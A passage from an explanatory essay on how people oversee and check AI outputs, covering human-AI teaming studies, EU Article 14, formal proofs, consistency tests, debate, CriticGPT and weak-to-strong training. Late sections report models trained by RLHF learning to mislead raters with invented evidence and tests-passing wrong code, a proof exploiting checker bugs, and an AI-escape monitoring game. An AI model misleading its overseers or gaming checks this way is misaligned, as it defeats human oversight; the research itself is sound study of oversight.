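The mixed results for faces, mammograms and diagnosis fit a broader pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put the comparisons on a common scale, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of individual results, which gives a measure called Hedges' *g*.

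On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that compares staff with and without AI could therefore see a clear improvement without realising that the AI alone would have done better.

| Comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone | Average effect (*g*) |
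|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. They illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%.

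If people and the AI made independent errors on the hotel reviews, they would have disagreed on about 48% of them. Assuming people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed, they would have needed to be right in about 60% of these disagreements to reach 69% overall. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have been right in 69% of the disagreements. If errors were also independent with the birds, at least one side would have been right about 95% of the time, so people came fairly close to the best possible result.

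Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Confidence figures could still help if they are accurate and people act on them correctly, as the calculations above assume. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

One possible reason for the poor results is that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. In the typical study, participants had no practice and worked through about 30 cases in a single session.

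People and models together tended to beat the better of the two alone when people got both explanations and the right answers (*g* = 0.30, though the plausible range included zero), but did worse when people got explanations without the right answers (*g* = −0.31). Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, because none of the studies tested the same task with and without this feedback. It is still plausible that people need to see a model fail before they can learn when to doubt it.

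In practice, many checkers get little feedback of this kind. A radiologist may not learn for a year or more that a mammogram showed an early cancer. Checkers also learn slowly when errors are rare. Someone who checks a model that is right 99.9% of the time sees on average one error in 1,000 cases, and may need to see several more before a pattern becomes clear.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most of today's language models, and their tasks may not be typical of real work. Both limits make the size of the average effect less certain. There is stronger evidence that people add less when they perform worse than the AI, because the later face-matching study found the same thing.

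### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems for identifying people and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The system's design and instructions must also help these people "remain aware" of automation bias.

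These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026. An amending law, available on EUR-Lex, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law cites delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The article does not require an overseer to be more accurate than the system, and a less accurate person could meet several of its conditions, such as knowing the system's limits and being able to stop it. It is harder to meet the condition that oversight be effective, which the article links to preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The experiments suggest that a person who has been warned about automation bias and can overrule the system will often miss errors and overturn correct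 answers. If the system is much more accurate than the person, such oversight can increase the number of wrong decisions.

People are more likely to meet the requirement if the procedure lets them contribute something. They can judge the case before seeing the system's answer, and send disagreements to someone with better evidence. They can also watch for problems they can detect without being more accurate than the system on individual cases. In the British mammography study, for example, a trial run at 12 sites showed that the software's threshold needed adjusting because the new images differed from the earlier ones.

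Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them is right 82% of the time, like the unaided participants in the study by Carragher and colleagues, and their errors are independent, both would accept a false match 3% of the time, but both would confirm a true match only 67% of the time. If seeing the system's answer makes each of them accept half of the false matches, both would accept a quarter of them, and more if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Trained examiners should do better. National or EU law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police and border control, although a false match can have especially serious consequences there.

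Regulators also lack a clear way to establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but has to watch people work to find out whether they press it at the right time. One option is to slip cases with known wrong answers into the normal workload and count how many the overseers catch, and how many correct answers they overturn. Article 14 sets no minimum for either.

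## Checks that do not require knowing the answer

In most of these experiments, people checked a model by doing the same task and comparing answers, so their own accuracy limited what they could add. Some checks avoid this limit. People can sometimes confirm an answer they couldn't have found themselves, for example by comparing a photo with a satellite map of the coordinates the model gave. They can also wait to see whether a prediction comes true, or ask the model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent.

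### Answers that are easier to confirm than to find

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking a proposed pair, such as 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. Someone who is bad at finding factors can therefore still catch every wrong answer.

The same is true in algebra. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses a false claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Multiplying out the brackets gives *x*³ + *x*² − *x* − 1 instead. Setting *x* to 0 exposes the error even faster, because one side is then 1 and the other −1. A single mismatch like this refutes the claim, but a single match wouldn't prove it, since both sides are 0 at *x* = 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)².

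In July 2026 a check of this kind settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that dated from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero at a given point, the map can be undone near that point, because inputs very close to it all give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

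Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. He had found it using the company's Fable model. The map turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into these three:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

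The input (0, 0, −1/4) makes nearly every term zero and gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The three outputs are then

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. The checker must also calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This calculation is longer but routine.

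Fields medalist Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. The determinant of a map this complicated could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, but a single polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

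The calculation shows that the map works but not why. Tao's post explains much of this, starting from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. If a cubic polynomial is the product of three different linear factors, any of the three can serve as the linear part, so three different inputs give the same output. A further condition keeps the linear and quadratic polynomials from sharing a root, so a small change to the inputs can't swap their roots, and the map can still be undone locally. But Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step and checked it by calculation.

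A counterexample settles only the claim it contradicts. This one shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. If the conjecture is true in two dimensions, confirming it would take a proof, because no single example can confirm a claim about infinitely many maps.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, a widely used system, accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel verifies it. Someone who cannot follow the argument can still check the proof by running the kernel.

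On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the pattern of the prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and has no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

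The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

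People still have to check that the code proves the right thing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London discussed them on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, he counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily be misled.

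The formal proof can also be right when the written one is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the false factorisation above as part of a proof and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The researchers also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code, and found that some of the written estimates were stronger than the ones the code proved. They claim that the code does not show the written proof to be right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

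The checking program may have bugs too. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker. It exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

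Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, then supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker cannot accept a contradiction. The software that runs the checker could still have faults, so Lean also includes a version of it in another programming language, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

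A correct proof may also teach people very little. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that they released the declaration days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Cohn writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas but still be very unpleasant to work through.

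Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He pointed out that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb. The two sides don't disagree about whether the proofs are correct. The formal check is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand it.

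### Waiting for the outcome

Many answers cannot be proved correct, but people can check them just by recording what eventually happens. A program wins or loses a game, a predicted event happens or doesn't, and a designed molecule works or fails in the laboratory.

Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to a chosen target molecule, and each design has an independent 11% chance of binding. Even this low success rate can be useful if a laboratory test reliably identifies the failures, because the chance that at least one of 20 designs will bind is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. However, a protein that binds its target may still be useless or harmful as a medicine, and finding that out takes further tests.

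Such tests take time and money. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology requires real laboratory work. Computer simulations are cheaper, but OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that they often have limited value for judging protein models, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

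Forecasts can take years to check, and one outcome is weak evidence of how good the model is. If a model gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Ten such forecasts are not enough either. Suppose the events a model rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time. There is still a 38% chance that at least eight of the ten will happen, which would make the model look well calibrated.

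Detecting rare failures requires far more trials. If a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 1,000 flawless trials, a failure rate of one in 333 is still plausible. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flawless trials. Even that many would be weak evidence about later cases that differed from the ones tested.

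### Go programs that lose to unusual play

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much stronger than any human player in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo failed to defend in time. Letting KataGo examine up to ten million positions per move did not reliably prevent this.

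A strong amateur player on the research team learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman Go programs. A later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), describes the positions this kind of attack creates as easy for a person to handle correctly.

A record of wins measures how well a program plays in the positions its opponents usually create. Strong players rarely make rings like these, so KataGo could win almost every game without learning to defend them. As with altered traffic signs, average results are a poor guide to how the program will do against someone looking for a weak spot.

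KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. The researchers then trained their attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from this attack too, but a new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The extra training made attacks less successful but did not remove the weakness. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat those programs too.

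### Consistency tests

A consistency test looks for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team can't win the tournament without doing so. If the figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about football.

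If a model's answers break any rule that true answers must obey, at least one of them is false, though the test doesn't show which. False answers can also obey the rule. For example, if a model gives every event a 50% chance, its chances that an event will and won't happen always add up to 100%, as they should, but its forecasts are useless.

A contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. These add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one of the two figures is off by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the right probability is.

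Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should not affect its rating. For example, rotating a board without pawns should make no difference when castling is impossible, because the other pieces' moves don't depend on which way the board faces. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount.

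| What the researchers did | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Played the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Played the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

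Large contradictions were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A beginner can see that the two estimates can't both be right.

The first row's rates may be higher partly because the researchers took the largest difference among several versions of each board. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers found up to nine times as many severe failures when they searched for bad positions instead of picking positions at random.

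They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of figures such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
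| Forecasts for two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires *P*(*A* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) to equal *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*A*), since both are the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. The rates in this row look worse partly because the researchers measured violations by taking the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reached the threshold of 0.2.

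When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a known test without making its answers more consistent in general.

In a legal test of bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions that made each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Another model judged whether cases involved human rights violations. When the researchers reworded the fact that this model weighted most heavily, the model reversed half of its findings of no violation and 7% of its findings of a violation. People still have to judge whether the rule behind each test is sound. Few people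 would argue that an extra crime should help a suspect get bail, but a reworded fact may have a slightly different legal meaning.

Daniel Paleka and other researchers developed the forecasting tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, gaining at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help people compare forecasters before the events happen, though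 it can't confirm that a particular forecast is right.

More recent models also contradict themselves, as Gemma 4 31B did in the portrait study and even the best models sometimes did on *Humanity's First Exam*.

A consistency test can miss a weakness that affects all the related questions equally. If a Go program misjudges ring-shaped groups in every orientation, rotating the board will not reveal the problem. Playing out the program's recommended moves might reveal it, if the program's rating of the position drops sharply once it detects that the ring is lost. However, the tester would have to start from a position with such a ring.

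### When checking is as hard as doing

One objection is that these checks work best on tasks with a clear answer, while people also want help with tasks that have none. Someone who follows a model's career advice never finds out how the alternative would have gone. A drug can pass every early test and still cause harm ten years later. A long report can mislead by leaving something out even if every statement in it is true, and only a reader who knows the subject can notice the omission.

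A long report is hard to check even when each claim in it is easy to check. If a report makes 200 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 13% chance that all of them are right. At five minutes per claim, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. A reader who checks 30 at random will almost certainly find an error if 20 of the 200 are wrong, but has only a 28% chance of finding one if two are wrong, and the report's conclusion could depend on one of those two.

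Mathematics has examples too. Cohn describes Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand. Bastounis and colleagues argue that deciding whether a formal proof is faithful to a written one is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case.

A task that is hard to check in general can still be manageable to check in a particular case. Bastounis and colleagues identified specific mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Finding one error also takes less work than ruling out all errors. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several readers had used AI models to identify problems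 in the draft.

Another reply is that people can ask a model for work in a form that is easier to check, such as coordinates instead of a description, a formal proof instead of an essay, or a report with an exact source for every claim. This shifts work from the checker to the model and makes false statements easier to catch, but it helps much less with omissions, and hardly at all with advice whose results take years to appear. With such advice, people can limit the damage by trying it on a small scale first and choosing steps they can reverse, but some decisions allow neither.

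## Using other models to help people check

A person who cannot tell whether a model's answer is right can ask another model to point out errors, find evidence or argue for a different answer. This is one approach to scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that are better at a task than their supervisors. Supervision includes checking answers and giving the ratings from which many models learn. The second model can also be wrong, so the person has to reach a reliable judgement using advice that may contain mistakes.

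### Non-experts with a model's help

Methods for supervising a model that beats every expert are hard to test, because there may be nobody who can judge the results. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more about a task than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good results from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good and bad sources.

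Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used questions with known answers instead of expert judges, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group of five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU. Another five answered 100 questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

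| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, unlike in the average experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. One likely reason is that participants could ask the model questions instead of just accepting or rejecting its answer. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that they could compare the answers. Participants whose questions were about a story asked for quotations, which they could look up in the text.

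Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but people supervising a superhuman model often would not have those answers. The feedback may have helped participants learn when to trust the model, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the test.

The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%) and had beaten the model. The exclusions fit the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but they remove cases in which the model might not have helped. The remaining participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

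### Written critiques

A model can also help by listing the faults in a piece of work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code.

To create CriticGPT's training data, contractors took code written by ChatGPT, added subtle bugs and wrote down what they had done. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Another model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

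When CriticGPT reviews new code, it generates 28 possible critiques and picks one based on each one's predicted rating and the number of passages it criticises. Giving more weight to the number of passages catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms.

CriticGPT caught more of the added bugs than contractors who reviewed the same Python code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat CriticGPT, so the comparison is with typical paid reviewers, not the best ones.

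CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They helped mainly by deleting bad comments, which may take less skill than finding the bugs.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, they asked people to look again. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was that low only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the critic selecting the more doubtful answers for review. Some reviewers may also have accepted a wrong criticism, since nobody had a list of the real faults.

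### Debate

A critique can mislead someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped false claims would be harder to defend than true ones, because the opposing model would point out the errors.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each question had two possible answers, with one assigned to each debater. Each debater had the story and wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. The judge then read the debate and chose an answer.

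For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

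The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the model judge more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent, but less accurate in consultancy, because nobody challenged the wrong arguments.

When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, often by picking weak quotations. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

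The judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story, and the verified quotations gave them reliable pieces of it. Without verification, a debater could invent passages and the judge could not tell. A superhuman model's advantage might instead be better reasoning, and there may be nothing like a verified quotation to help a judge check a step of reasoning they cannot follow.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions for which the judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but on the tasks with equal information it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate on these tasks, made no statistically significant difference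 to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate.

The researchers suspect that debate would work better if developers trained judges for it, since most models get far more training in answering questions directly than in judging debates. They also did not train the debaters to win, though the original proposal requires it.

In another part of the study, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they rejected more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

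### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A strong model trained on people's imperfect labels may still learn to do better than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out what it was capable of.

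Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the performance gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019). GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed in its original training, so that model's labels mainly had to show it which task to do.

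The student also copied some of its teacher's mistakes. To reduce this, the researchers rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Students recovered less of the gap on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

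Stopping training at the right moment also helped, because students increasingly copied their teachers' errors as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about another 15 percentage points of the gap. But the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers, which supervisors of a superhuman model may not have.

Later work clarifies when the method should succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the teacher's quality and the training goal, and it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Weaker models can help stronger ones in other ways too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites many studies in which feedback from small, specialised checking models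 improved a strong language model in some respect.

### How success changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between two models. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess:

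*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) / 400))

Here *p* is the overseer's chance of winning, *E*_G is the overseer's rating and *E*_H is the opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model has enough general ability to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed all three stages. The table describes the lines they fitted to the oversight games.

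| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia: five players look for a hidden enemy among them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge picks the right answer | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Code: a reviewer looks for a deliberately added fault | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
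| Role-play: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. The code result is less alarming than it looks because the faults written by more capable models were no harder to detect, even though those models were better at writing faults that worked.

The success rates assume that the overseer can work in stages. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final opponent is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With a single stage, the overseer succeeds 15% of the time. With two equal stages, each overseer is 50 points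 behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, each overseer is slightly ahead and succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed 16% of the time. Two stages are therefore best in this example.

The estimates for a 400-point gap are uncertain. The general ability scores of the models in the study differed by at most 274 points, so the estimates rely on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. They also assume that the stages are independent, although a mistake in one stage could make the next more likely to fail. The researchers told the models which roles to play, and models might behave differently outside a game.

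### Convincing wrong answers

Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If those people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For questions about long passages, 35 people could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For programs, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes per program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted wrong answers much more often after it.

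| Task and source of the training ratings | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained on ratings of similar answers, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers about passages, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed the tests that the students wrote.

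Automatic stand-ins for people gave the ratings used in training. For programs, the stand-in only checked whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The result for programs therefore shows what can happen when training rewards passing a weak check, whether a person or a computer does the checking.

Better ratings can reduce the problem, but only if someone knows the correct answers. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The time limits were short, so people might also make fewer mistakes with more time, or with help from critiques and debates. But Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. The models were small, with about seven billion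 adjustable numbers each, and are now long out of date.

### Models that make the same mistakes

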